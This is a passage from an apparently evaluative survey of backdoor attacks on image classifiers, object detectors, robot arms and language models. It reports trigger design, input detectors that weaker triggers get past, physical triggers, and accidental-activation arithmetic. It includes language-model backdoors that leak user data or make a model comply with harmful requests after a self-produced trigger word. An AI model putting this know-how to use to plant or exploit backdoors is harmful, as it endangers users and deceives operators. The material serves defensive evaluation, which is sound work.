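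For each attack, they chose a measure of strength, such as the trigger's size or opacity. They trained a separate model at each strength and tested every model at every strength. The table gives some of their results for a square patch on CIFAR-10. An opacity of 1.0 hides the picture underneath completely, and a success rate of about 10% means the trigger has no effect.

| Opacity in training | Used at 0.3 | Used at 0.5 | Used at 0.7 | Used at 1.0 |
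|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 99% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 46% | 97% | 99.98% |

A model trained on a faint trigger usually responds to a stronger one too, provided the faint trigger is strong enough to create a backdoor. A model trained only on a strong trigger still responds if the trigger fades slightly, but stops responding as it fades further. When the trigger was fully opaque in training, reducing its opacity to 0.7 in use lowered the attack success rate by only three points, while reducing it to 0.3 lowered the rate to zero.

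However, a stronger trigger can work less well. On face photos, a small patch that the model had learned at 8 pixels wide worked 99.8% of the time at that width but only 34% of the time at 24 pixels. The researchers attribute such failures to the small overlap between the two patches. A service that enlarges pictures could therefore also defeat some patches.

An attacker who expects the trigger to fade can prepare for it by training with triggers of different opacities. Lin and colleagues gave half of the poisoned images a trigger opacity of 0.7 and the other half 0.1. When the trigger was later used at different opacities, the lowest success rate was 92.77%, compared with 10.61% for the best single training opacity. Mixing 1.0 and 0.1 gave 66.98%, although the paper's abstract reports 92.77% for that mixture.

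The most important result for judging a defense comes from Lin and colleagues' tests of two detectors that inspect inputs while the model is in use. STRIP blends an input with other images, and Scale-Up multiplies its pixel values. Both treat an input as suspicious if the model's answer hardly changes. The researchers scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

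They compared the trigger at full opacity and at an opacity of 0.7 on a model trained with the full-opacity trigger. The success rates differ slightly from those in the table because this was a separate test.

| Opacity in use | Attack success rate | Scale-Up AUC | STRIP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.65% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 91.62% | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Weakening the trigger lowered the attack's success rate by eight percentage points and left Scale-Up only slightly better than guessing. Some of the weaker triggers escaped detection because they no longer activated the backdoor, but this can explain only a little of the drop in detection. If the 8% that failed looked just like clean images and nothing else changed, Scale-Up's AUC would fall only to about 0.92.

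The effect on end-to-end success can be large. Suppose, again with invented detection rates, that a detector blocks 90% of full-strength triggers and 30% of weaker ones, whether or not they would have activated the backdoor. If every trigger is delivered and nothing else damages it, the full-strength trigger succeeds about 10% of the time (0.10 × 0.9965) and the weaker one about 64% (0.70 × 0.9162). An evaluator who tests the detector only with the trigger at its training strength will therefore overestimate how well it stops attacks, even though the backdoor works best at that strength.

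## Triggers made of physical objects

An attacker standing in front of a security camera can't edit the image that reaches the model, so the trigger has to be something in the scene. The attacker must be able to get the object and wear it or place it within the sensor's view. The model has to recognize it from different angles and distances and in different light. A trigger that meets all these requirements is called physically realizable.

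Some laboratory attacks use a noise-like pattern across a whole image as the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) points out that nobody can realistically create such a pattern with a real object. Other triggers are easy to print, but the model may not recognize them when their position or size changes. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture, with a small patch in the top-left corner as the trigger. When they moved the patch across a grid of 144 positions, it worked only about 4% of the time on average. A patch learned at 50 pixels wide worked up to 87% of the time at that width and less often at others.

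A person walking toward a camera changes the trigger's position and size in the image with every step, so a backdoor that depends on a fixed position and size would rarely activate in the street. To solve this, Liu and colleagues used a mug as the trigger, photographed it from several angles, and pasted the photos into the training pictures at many sizes and positions.

Camera angle and distance can also weaken a physical trigger. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes tests with printed stickers in which some older attacks became much weaker when the camera turned or the target was off-center, while a trigger resembling a QR code was less affected. *CIS-BA* (2025) puts the range of an earlier physical attack at 10 meters. The paper's own trigger, which depends on how objects interact in space, worked almost every time in four test videos and about 5% less often in two videos with more extreme angles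 and longer distances. An evaluator therefore needs to know where the camera is before deciding whether an object counts as a trigger.

### Everyday objects on faces

Wenger and colleagues conducted the founding study of physical triggers, which tested whether ordinary objects could fool face recognition. They took 3,205 phone photographs of 10 volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 photographs and one of seven objects, all available in shops, in the other 2,670.

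The researchers labeled some of the trigger photographs with one target person's name and fine-tuned three face-recognition models on a mix of these and ordinary photographs. The attack succeeded if a model then gave the target's name to someone else wearing the object. The table gives success rates when poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training data, averaged over ten choices of target.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
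|---|---|---|---|
| Colored dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

All the objects except the earrings worked well once the attacker had poisoned 15% to 25% of the training data, which is a large share for an outsider to supply.

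Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker. They added their volunteers' photographs to a collection showing 65 public figures and poisoned only a quarter of the photographs they added, with a public figure as the target. Sunglasses still worked 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but white tape fell to 68%. An attacker who supplies photographs of only some of the people can therefore still succeed, but how often depends on the object.

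The attacker may not have to photograph anyone wearing the object. In another experiment, the researchers pasted digital sunglasses and bandanas onto ordinary training photographs. Real sunglasses and bandanas then activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones.

To check whether the triggers would still work with a poor camera, they also blurred the test photographs, compressed them and added noise. The sunglasses and bandana stayed effective even when these changes noticeably reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary faces. For some other objects, attack success fell along with accuracy. In a small test on new video, filmed in a different setting with a different phone, the bandana worked 95% of the time, compared with 98% in the photographs.

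These results are strong evidence that physical triggers can work, at least when the camera gets a good view of a face. They provide less evidence about a ceiling camera that captures faces from above and at a small size.

### Why earrings failed

The earrings' size probably wasn't the problem, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. To test whether location was, Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earring to the middle of the face and trained new models. The earring's success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the other objects off the face lowered their success rates. At the neck, the sunglasses fell from 99% to 81% and the bandana from 98% to 72%.

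Maps of the image regions that influenced the models' decisions fit this explanation. Even the model with the earring backdoor relied mostly on features of the face, so an object beside the face had little influence.

The paper concludes that triggers off the face fail, but in DenseNet, sunglasses at the neck worked 100% of the time and the bandana 95%. Clean accuracy, however, fell to 82% and 64% respectively. Wenger and colleagues suggest that when a model can't easily learn the object, it learns some facial features from the poisoned photographs instead, and then misidentifies ordinary people who have those features. The attack still fails, because the owner of a face-recognition system will not keep using it if it gets a third of ordinary faces wrong.

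This limit comes from the task. Clothes are useful cues for detecting whole people, and an attacker can exploit that with a shirt.

### Four defenses that missed the objects

Wenger and colleagues then tested four well-known defenses on the backdoored models, leaving out the earrings:

- Neural Cleanse searches a model for small changes that push any input toward one label.
- Spectral Signatures looks for training examples that produce unusual activity inside the model.
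- Activation Clustering groups training examples by the neurons they activate.
- STRIP is the input detector that blends images together.

The figures for Neural Cleanse are the share of backdoored models in which it found a backdoor. The figures for the other defenses are the share of trigger photographs that each defense caught.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
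|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Spectral Signatures caught 40% of the poisoned photographs, but removing them and retraining the model lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points. Activation Clustering flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs, so it was no better than guessing.

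The defenses other than STRIP seem to have failed because the objects are so ordinary. The yellow square in *BadNets* activated neurons of its own, which a defense can find, but sunglasses and tattoos activated many of the same neurons as ordinary faces. STRIP failed because blending left the real object too faint to control the model's answer, so the model responded to triggered photographs as it did to clean ones.

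All four defenses date from 2018 or 2019, so newer ones may do better. Still, an evaluation that tests a defense only against digital patches doesn't show whether it can find a backdoor triggered by a bandana.

### When the wrong sunglasses activate the backdoor

Using an ordinary object as a trigger has a drawback for the attacker because other people own similar ones. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers wearing 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewelry, and counted how often each activated the backdoor.

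The bandana backdoor was easy to set off by accident. More than half of the 26 accessories activated it over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often. The sunglasses backdoor looked much safer for the attacker. The same accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it.

But three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. When the researchers trained new models on only the other seven, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor 100% of the time, and the average for the 26 accessories rose above 50%.

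Both experiments used the same sunglasses. With eyeglass wearers in the training data, the model had to learn that glasses alone don't identify the target, so it had to rely on features more specific to the attacker's pair. Without those people, it could treat anything similar as the trigger. Removing three people also made the dataset smaller, but this is unlikely to explain such a large change.

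A trigger can therefore be selective in one company's system and useless in another's, depending on whose faces each company used for training. An attacker who poisons a dataset without seeing the rest of it can't be sure which case applies, though an evaluator who knows the training population can check.

The attacker can reduce false activations from similar objects by adding correctly labeled photographs of people wearing them to the training data, though this means planting more photographs. Wenger and colleagues did this with five other bandanas, and false activations fell a lot but did not disappear. How much the remaining false activations would hurt the attacker depends on how often people wear similar objects in front of the camera.

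### Shirts and road signs

Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a blue T-shirt as the trigger in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*. The shirt cost about $3.50 from an online retailer. The backdoor makes an object detector fail to detect a person wearing or standing near the shirt. They trained four detectors using 552 photographs of the shirt and tested them on 19 videos (about 11,800 frames), including one of a crowded cafeteria.

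Three of the detectors find and name objects in a single step, and for these the average success rate was above 98% in nearly all of the six general scenarios. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Poisoning 3% of its training data did not reliably make people disappear, but when the attacker also controlled the training process, the average success rate rose to as much as 94%. The same shirt may therefore be usable by a company that trains other people's detectors but not by one that only supplies pictures.

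Distance and lighting affected the attack most, because they determined how well the camera captured the shirt. An attacker who wears the shirt can choose when to walk past. But Ma and colleagues also describe a version in which the trigger is an organization's uniform and a self-driving car fails to detect the people wearing it. The victims then present the trigger every working day, in any light, and the attack only has to work occasionally. Ma and colleagues also criticize earlier work for not checking whether the same style of shirt in another color activates the backdoor, a danger that Wenger and colleagues also found with bandanas.

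In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that poisoning a detector's training data with digitally added triggers did not produce attacks that worked on real signs and vehicles. This method does work against classifiers, as it did with the pasted sunglasses. The difference may be that a detector has to find a small object in a large, changing scene as well as name it. According to *BadDet+*, Doan and colleagues improved the attack by adding pictures of real triggers to the training data. An evaluator who sees a high success rate for digital stickers on a traffic-sign detector should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the attack on a real sign.

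### Objects that redirect a robot

More recent work puts physical triggers in front of robots. Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, a written instruction and often the positions of the arm's joints into movements. Developers train these models on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task, and an attacker can poison some of these recordings.

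*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) reports an attack on a real robot arm with a blue cup as the trigger. When the cup is on the table, the attack is meant to make the robot ignore its instruction, pick up the cup and place it on a white plate. For each of four tasks, the training data contained 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones. The researchers ran each task 20 times without the cup and 20 times with it.

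| Instructed task | Done without the cup | Cup placed on the plate | Instructed task failed with the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Toy apple into bowl | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Yellow cup into tray | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Two-step task with apple, bowl and tray | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All tasks | 48 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 72 of 80 |

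The 72 failures overstate the effect of the backdoor. The robot also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so only about 40 of the failures can be attributed to the cup. On the ordinary tasks, an unpoisoned robot succeeded in 62.5% of trials and the backdoored one in 60%, so an owner comparing the two would notice nothing wrong.

The 46 trials in which the cup ended up on the plate are much better evidence of control, because a clumsy robot often drops an apple but is very unlikely to complete the attacker's whole task by chance. Unpoisoned models never completed it in simulation.

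The same type of model reached the attacker's goal in 80.3% of simulated trials, about 23 percentage points more often than on the real arm. Ordinary performance fell even more, from 93.2% in simulation to 60% on the real arm. The tasks were different, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that most of the drop in the attack's success came from the difficulty of controlling a real arm rather than from a failure to recognize the cup. If so, the attack would succeed more often on a robot with better control.

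The attack is harder than the use of only two poisoned demonstrations suggests. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights and fine-tunes it with a procedure that keeps the clean demonstrations from outweighing the poisoned ones. In simulation, two earlier attacks that only mixed in the same share of poisoned demonstrations reached the goal just 14% and 17% of the time with this type of model. Someone who slips two recordings into another company's dataset should expect a success rate closer to those.

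One of the two earlier attacks comes from *AttackVLA* (2025) and needs a phrase in the robot's instruction as well as an object in view. Requiring both makes accidental activation less likely, but the attacker has to control both what is on the table and what the instruction says, or wait for a user who happens to say the phrase.

### Ordinary objects beside an industrial arm

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. The tasks were sorting screws by color and packing parts onto a tray. The triggers were common workshop objects placed away from the parts, near the edge of the overhead camera's view. The backdoor was meant to make the arm drop an item while lifting it when the trigger was present.

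With five poisoned demonstrations, a tenth of the training data, the attack worked in 8 to 10 of 10 runs, depending on the arm and the task. Without the trigger, the arms completed their normal tasks in 8 to 10 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely, since nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to almost 100%.

The arm can drop a screw safely, so safety systems that limit speed and force will not prevent this. Those limits also constrain the attacker, because the arm's controller would reject a planted movement that exceeded them.

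The object's position mattered for defense. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that finds suspicious areas away from the parts and removes them from the image before it reaches the model. With the trigger on the table and the filter running, the arm completed the sorting task in all five test runs. They also counted one successful attack in those runs, so the arm presumably recovered afterwards. When they fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations instead, the attack still succeeded in three or four of five runs.

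An attacker who knew about the filter could put the trigger on a part or on the arm, since the filter covers neither. Zhang and colleagues point out that the moving arm would then often hide the trigger from the camera. They didn't test such a trigger, so its success rate is unknown, but getting past the filter this way would make the attack less reliable.

### A starting pose as the trigger

A physical trigger doesn't have to be visible to a camera. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the position of the robot's own joints at the start of a task. If s₀ is the normal starting pose, written as six joint angles, the trigger is

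s_trigger = s₀ + t

where t is a small change to those angles. The researchers used a search algorithm to find a change large enough for the model to learn but small enough for people to overlook. In 10% of the demonstrations they used this pose and reversed the movements that followed, so that the arm would fail at its task.

They compared this trigger, in simulation and on a small real robot arm, with two earlier attacks that use visible objects. The table shows their results averaged over five models and all tasks.

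| Trigger | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Visible object (TrojanRobot) | 79% | 56% |
| Visible object (BadVLA) | 82% | 67% |
| Starting pose | 82% | 94% |

The three triggers performed similarly in simulation. On the real arm, the object triggers did much worse, which Guo and colleagues attribute to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background. The pose trigger avoided this problem because joint-angle readings don't depend on lighting.

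These figures count any failed task as a success for the attacker, but the arms with the pose backdoor failed about 11% of the time even without a trigger. The simulated tasks also differed from the real ones, which may be why the pose appears to work better in reality. The results don't show that visible objects are always weak triggers on real arms, since Zhang and colleagues got much higher rates with theirs.

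The pose trigger is hard to use mainly because the attacker needs access to the arm. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker is a maintenance technician who calibrates the arm and can set its joints before a task. They reasonably argue that this is realistic in a closed factory, where an outsider couldn't place an object either. In a shop or a home, though, a visitor could easily leave a cup on a table but would have trouble resetting a robot's joints unnoticed. The cup would therefore be more usable there, although the pose would be more reliable.

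### A "physical" trigger that needs the camera feed

In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) combined a starting pose with an image pattern, so the backdoor activates only when both are present. They call the two parts "physical triggers". In tests on recorded robot data, the combination produced the attacker's movement in 79% of samples for a sorting task and 43% for a pick-and-place task.

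Neither part comes from the scene, however. Software adds the image pattern, two faint checkerboards, to every camera frame. The pose trigger uses the same formula as Guo and colleagues' trigger, but the attack feeds the altered joint angles to the model at every step, wherever the arm really is. A technician who set the arm to that pose would reproduce only the first reading, because the true angles change as soon as the arm moves.

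An attacker would need to control the software between the sensors and the model to use the attack as tested. Under the paper's threat model, the attacker can only poison training demonstrations and cannot change how the model runs. Such an attacker could plant the backdoor but would have no way to deliver the trigger.

The paper includes photographs of a real arm misbehaving, but Syeda and Elmahallawy state that they scripted these movements to illustrate the idea and leave tests of a poisoned model on a real arm to future work. The 79% is therefore no evidence that the trigger is viable in a deployment where the attacker can reach the table but not the software.

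## How often the trigger occurs by chance

Words, objects and voices used as triggers can also appear by chance, so an evaluator needs to know how often they do in the deployment's ordinary traffic. Attackers who present the trigger themselves want one that nobody else uses, while those who rely on ordinary users to present it need one that the intended victims use often and other people use rarely.

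A rare trigger also makes the backdoor easier to plant. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) points out that a model learns to associate a common pattern with normal behavior, which makes the pattern a poor trigger. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned examples to a dataset of a million, and 0.1% of the clean examples already contain the trigger, the trigger appears about 1,000 times with normal behavior and only 250 times with the attacker's. The paper's threshold for a rare pattern is less than 10% of clean examples. That may be rare enough to plant a backdoor, but a trigger that appears in one of every ten or twenty inputs would be unlikely to stay secret.

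A trigger can also be too rare. Yang and colleagues used the rare string "cf" as a trigger in movie reviews. They then deleted each word of a review in turn and used a language model to score how natural the rest was. Deleting the trigger changed the score so much that the trigger always ranked among the most suspicious tenth of the words. A filter can catch such a trigger before it reaches the model, so an attacker facing a filter needs a trigger that is unusual but still looks normal.

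### Counting accidental activations

The expected number of accidental activations is a product of three quantities:

Expected accidental activations = N × q × a

Here N is the number of ordinary inputs, q is the share of them that contain the trigger or something close to it by chance, and a is the probability that such an input activates the backdoor. If the attacker also makes M deliberate attempts with an end-to-end success rate of s, then

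Share of activations the attacker intended = (M × s) ÷ (M × s + N × q × a)

For a victim-presented trigger, M is the number of triggered inputs from the intended victims, and N is the number of inputs from everyone else.

Some published figures cover only q or only a. Yang and colleagues define the false triggered rate as the attack success rate of a phrase that isn't the real trigger. They measured it by inserting fragments of their trigger sentence into the test reviews, because a test set contains too few reviews that already include them. The rate therefore estimates a but not q. The fragment about watching the movie last weekend activated the backdoor 93% of the time, and the one about a nearby cinema 40%.

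Suppose a website receives 10,000 negative reviews a month, and one in 1,000 contains a fragment that activates the backdoor 94% of the time. The backdoor then activates by accident about nine times a month. If only one in a million contains the fragment, the backdoor activates by accident about once in nine years, even though the false triggered rate is still 94%.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a defense against backdoors triggered by the ordinary words "please", "function" and "given", which occur in 0.1%, 15% and 23% of the clean coding instructions in its training data. If "given" always activated the backdoor, almost a quarter of such requests would produce the attacker's output, and the operator would notice within hours. "Please" is probably rare in this data because of how people write training examples, and people typing to an assistant are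 likely to use it more often. An evaluator should therefore count triggers in the deployment's own logs where possible.

### Combinations of words

An attacker can make a trigger rarer by requiring several words together. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* studies this with agents that send a user's stored personal details to the attacker. In its scenario, the attacker publishes a model as an assistant for a particular group, such as video streamers, Alzheimer's caregivers, or AI students. The backdoor activates when a question contains every word of a combination, in any order. For streamers, the combination could be the names of a recording program and a streaming site. The victims supply these words themselves when they ask for help.

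The researchers tested each model on 1,000 questions with the trigger and 5,000 general questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The false activation rate on the general questions already combines q and a, so it can replace q × a in the formulas. The table gives the results for the smallest of the three models, with success rates averaged over the three groups. The last two columns show the formulas' results for a hypothetical deployment with 100 triggered questions from intended victims and a million ordinary questions.

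| Words in the trigger | Success rate | False activation rate | Accidental activations | Share intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 1.2% | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 0.3% | 3,000 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 0.2% | 2,000 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 98.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.9% |

With two words, the backdoor activates for about 96 of the 100 intended questions and about 3,000 of the others, so only about 3% of activations are ones the attacker intended. This happens even with a false activation rate of 0.3%, because ordinary questions outnumber the intended ones by 10,000 to 1. For half of the activations to be intended, the false activation rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

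Most of the same backdoor's activations would be intended if the model attracted mainly the people it was made for. Suppose streamers ask it 10,000 questions, and 3,000 of these contain both words. The backdoor then activates for 2,880 of those questions and, at the same false activation rate, for about 21 of the other 7,000, so more than 99% of the activations are intended. This estimate is probably too favorable to the attacker, because a streaming question with only one of the two words is much closer to the trigger than a general question from Alpaca. If the backdoor activated for 5% of the other 7,000 questions, the intended share would fall to about 89%.

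Fewer questions contain a longer combination, so it reaches fewer victims. The success rates don't measure this because every triggered test question contained the whole combination. Suppose 40% of streamers' questions mention the recording program, 15% mention both the program and the streaming site, and 2% mention both of those and a particular technical standard. Out of 1,000 questions, a one-word trigger would activate the backdoor in about 378, a two-word trigger in 144 and a three-word trigger in 19. The researchers used two or three words in their later experiments as a compromise between reliability and false activations, but only data on real questions would show how many victims such a trigger reaches.

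The attacker needs chance only for the first activation in a conversation. After that, the attacker's server can send back text containing more trigger words, and the agent may repeat them in its answers. The backdoor can then activate again even if the user never types another trigger word. An accidental activation could lead to more in the same way, so an evaluator who counts each question separately may underestimate the total.

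Accidental activations hurt the attacker more when people can see their effects. The writer of a movie review can see that it was labeled wrongly. The data-stealing agent still gives a helpful answer, so a user who activates it by accident may notice nothing, and the attacker may welcome the extra data. But 3,000 unexpected requests to an unknown server give a network administrator many more chances to find the backdoor than 96 would.

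The size of the test limits what an evaluator can conclude about rare activations. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to five of the 5,000 general questions. Even if none of the 5,000 had activated the backdoor, the true rate could be as high as about 0.06%, at a 95% confidence level. This upper limit is the rate r that solves (1 − r)^5,000 = 0.05. A rate that high would cause about 600 accidental activations in a deployment with a million questions. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, an evaluator would need about 30,000 ordinary questions with no activations.

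### Inputs that resemble the trigger

A backdoor learned from examples usually responds to more than one exact pattern. Bandanas and sunglasses other than the attacker's activated face-recognition backdoors, and speakers who sounded like the target sometimes activated the speech backdoors that Krčo and colleagues planted. Counting only exact matches in a deployment's logs will therefore underestimate q.

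Souly and colleagues measure this with near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high whether they used few or many poisoned examples, so this backdoor was fairly precise. Subtracting near-trigger accuracy from 1 gives the probability a for the similar triggers tested, but not how often people use those triggers.

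Text that shares a trigger's format can activate a backdoor even when text with a similar meaning does not. Syeda and Elmahallawy tested a robot backdoor that requires both altered joint readings and a word in square brackets in the instruction. With the joint readings altered, the trained word activated the backdoor in 67% of samples. Two other bracketed words, KEY and STOP, did so in 48% and 32%, though neither appeared in training. Plain phrases such as "attack now" never activated it. The model had apparently learned the format more than the meaning, so an evaluator would have to count every bracketed word in the robot's instructions. Searching the logs only for synonyms of the trigger would miss most of the risk. Accidental activation would also require wrong joint readings.

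A camera also produces ordinary inputs very quickly. The trigger in *CIS-BA* is a particular spatial relation between two objects. The backdoor activated in 0.47% to 3.92% of video frames that showed both objects without that relation, mostly when the objects were close to the required positions. At 30 frames per second, that would average one accidental activation about every seven seconds at the low end and more than one per second at the high end. The activations would come in bursts as the objects passed through borderline positions, with long quiet periods in between. Frames without the two objects would presumably cause far fewer activations, so these rates apply only to places where both objects are often in view.

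### When the trigger is in the model's own answer

An attacker can also get the model to produce the trigger. In a chat, the model normally receives its own earlier answers along with each new message. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that activates when an earlier answer contains the word "dormant". The attacker first asks a harmless question that is likely to produce this word, then makes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. Neither of the attacker's messages contains the trigger, so a filter that checks only what users type will not find it.

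To choose the word, the researchers counted how often candidates occurred in three collections of conversations. The table gives how many rounds per million contained each word, where a round is one user message and the model's answer.

| Word | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 995,298 | 949,167 | 931,550 |
| explain | 56,717 | 54,984 | 52,700 |
| python | 9,629 | 14,224 | 39,435 |
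| penguin | 971 | 649 | 887 |
| dormant | 569 | 201 | 1,929 |
| petrichor | 79 | 0 | 42 |

"Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, would set off the backdoor by accident least often. But it is very hard to get a model to use such a rare word without asking a suspicious-looking question. "Penguin" is easier to produce, but only in conversations about a few topics. "Dormant" fits answers about volcanoes, bank accounts and biology, so the attacker can get the model to use it with many harmless questions.

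The frequency of "dormant" varies almost tenfold between the collections, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as consistently low. It is highest in WildChat, a collection of logs of real people using ChatGPT, where "dormant" is also twice as common as "penguin". An attacker or evaluator who looked only at ChatAlpaca would have badly underestimated how often the word comes up in real use.

The researchers then tested the attack on four models, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The third column gives the success rate when the word had appeared in the first answer. Multiplying it by how often the word appeared gives the chance that a whole attempt succeeds through the trigger. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered even though the word had not appeared.

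| Model | Word appeared | Success after the word | Whole attempt | Success without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 60% | 93.75% | 56% | 11% |
| Mistral | 50.5% | 100% | 50.5% | 4% |
| Gemma | 22% | 100% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 83.8% | 31% | 0% |

For LLaMA2, 0.60 × 0.9375 is about 0.56, well below the 93.75% given by the usual measure. An attacker could do better with better questions. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that often failed to produce the word, because they also wanted to test what happened without it. When they picked the five best questions by hand and asked each one 40 times, all four models produced the word every time. With those questions, the success rate for LLaMA2 would be close to 94%. The low figures for Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 therefore mostly reflect the choice of questions.

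The rate also depends on the word chosen. In a broadly similar test with LLaMA2, "innate" appeared 77% of the time and "recessive" only 37%.

The last column of the table suggests that the backdoor responds to more than the exact word "dormant". After an ordinary first question, LLaMA2 answered 2% of harmful requests and Gemma 1%. When the first question was meant to produce "dormant" but didn't, the rates were 11% and 17%. The topic of the question, or a word in the answer with a similar meaning, may have partly activated the backdoor.

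A chance occurrence of "dormant" does almost no harm, because the backdoor has an effect only if a harmful request follows. When a harmless question came after the word, 97% to 100% of the conversations contained nothing harmful. The formula for accidental activations must therefore include the probability that a harmful request comes next. Suppose a harmful request follows one in 1,000 rounds. In a million rounds like those in WildChat, "dormant" would appear 1,929 times, a harmful request would follow it about twice, and LLaMA2 would wrongly answer about two. Counting only the word's occurrences would overestimate the number of accidents almost a thousandfold. The people who made the harmful requests would get what they asked for and have little reason to report it.

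### Choosing a trigger for particular victims

An attacker who wants ordinary users to supply the trigger needs a phrase that people in the intended group are likely to use without encouragement, and that rarely activates the backdoor for anyone else. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls these requirements prevalence and specificity, respectively.

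In this attack, the backdoor is in the chat template, the software that assembles the prompt. The attacker republishes an open model with an altered template that adds hidden instructions when a chosen phrase appears. The choice of phrase determines who the victims are. They are people whose agents shop online if the phrase appears on checkout pages, or software developers if it is one that programmers use when they finish a project. Fogel and colleagues note that one template can contain several such triggers, each for a different group. An evaluator then has to add up the accidental activations from all of them.

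The template checks for exact words, so a similar phrase has no effect. In one set of tests, the template was altered to make models include the attacker's web address in their answers, and no model did so without the trigger phrase. Accidental activations therefore depend almost entirely on how often people outside the intended group use the exact phrase. Fogel and colleagues consider requests for precise answers common when people ask factual questions, and requests for references common when people use research assistants. These are reasonable guesses, but an evaluator would need the deployment's own logs to estimate the number of victims.

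Specificity is easy to overestimate. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measures it by dividing a word's frequency in texts from the intended victims' field by its frequency in general web text, and treats a ratio above 10 as specific. Suppose the intended victims send a share v of a deployment's inputs and use the trigger R times as often as everyone else. Then

Share of occurrences from intended victims = vR ÷ (vR + 1 − v)

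If the victims send 1% of the inputs and R is 10, they account for only about 9% of the trigger's occurrences. R would have to be 99 for them to account for half. The need for such a high ratio helps explain why combinations of words work well. If two words each have a ratio of 10 and occur independently within each group, the pair has a ratio of 100. It also explains why an attacker would advertise a model to a particular group, since that increases v.

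If a backdoor lowers the model's overall performance, its trigger can occur only so often before an operator is likely to notice. On factual questions, the altered template reduced average accuracy across 18 models from about 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was present. If 1% of users' questions contained the phrase, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.75 percentage points, which is less than the average variation of 1.7 points in the control tests, where the backdoor was inactive. If 10% contained it, accuracy would fall by 7.5 points, and an operator who checked answers regularly would probably investigate. A backdoor that harms users without making the answers worse could have a more common trigger.

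### Grammatical errors as a trigger

Some triggers are so common that they barely narrow down which users are affected. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in retrieval systems, which find passages relevant to a user's question. When a question contains grammatical errors, the backdoored system tends to return passages the attacker has added to the collection, such as spam or hate speech. The researchers wanted a trigger common enough to spread these passages widely but not so common that people would notice the attack.

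They tested five sets of questions and counted how often at least one of the attacker's passages appeared in the top five results.

| Question set | Correct questions, no backdoor | Correct questions, backdoor | Questions with errors, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 0.5% | 19% |
| WebQuestions | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |
| TREC | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 0.1% | 0.8% | 42% |
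| SQuAD | 0.2% | 1.5% | 52% |

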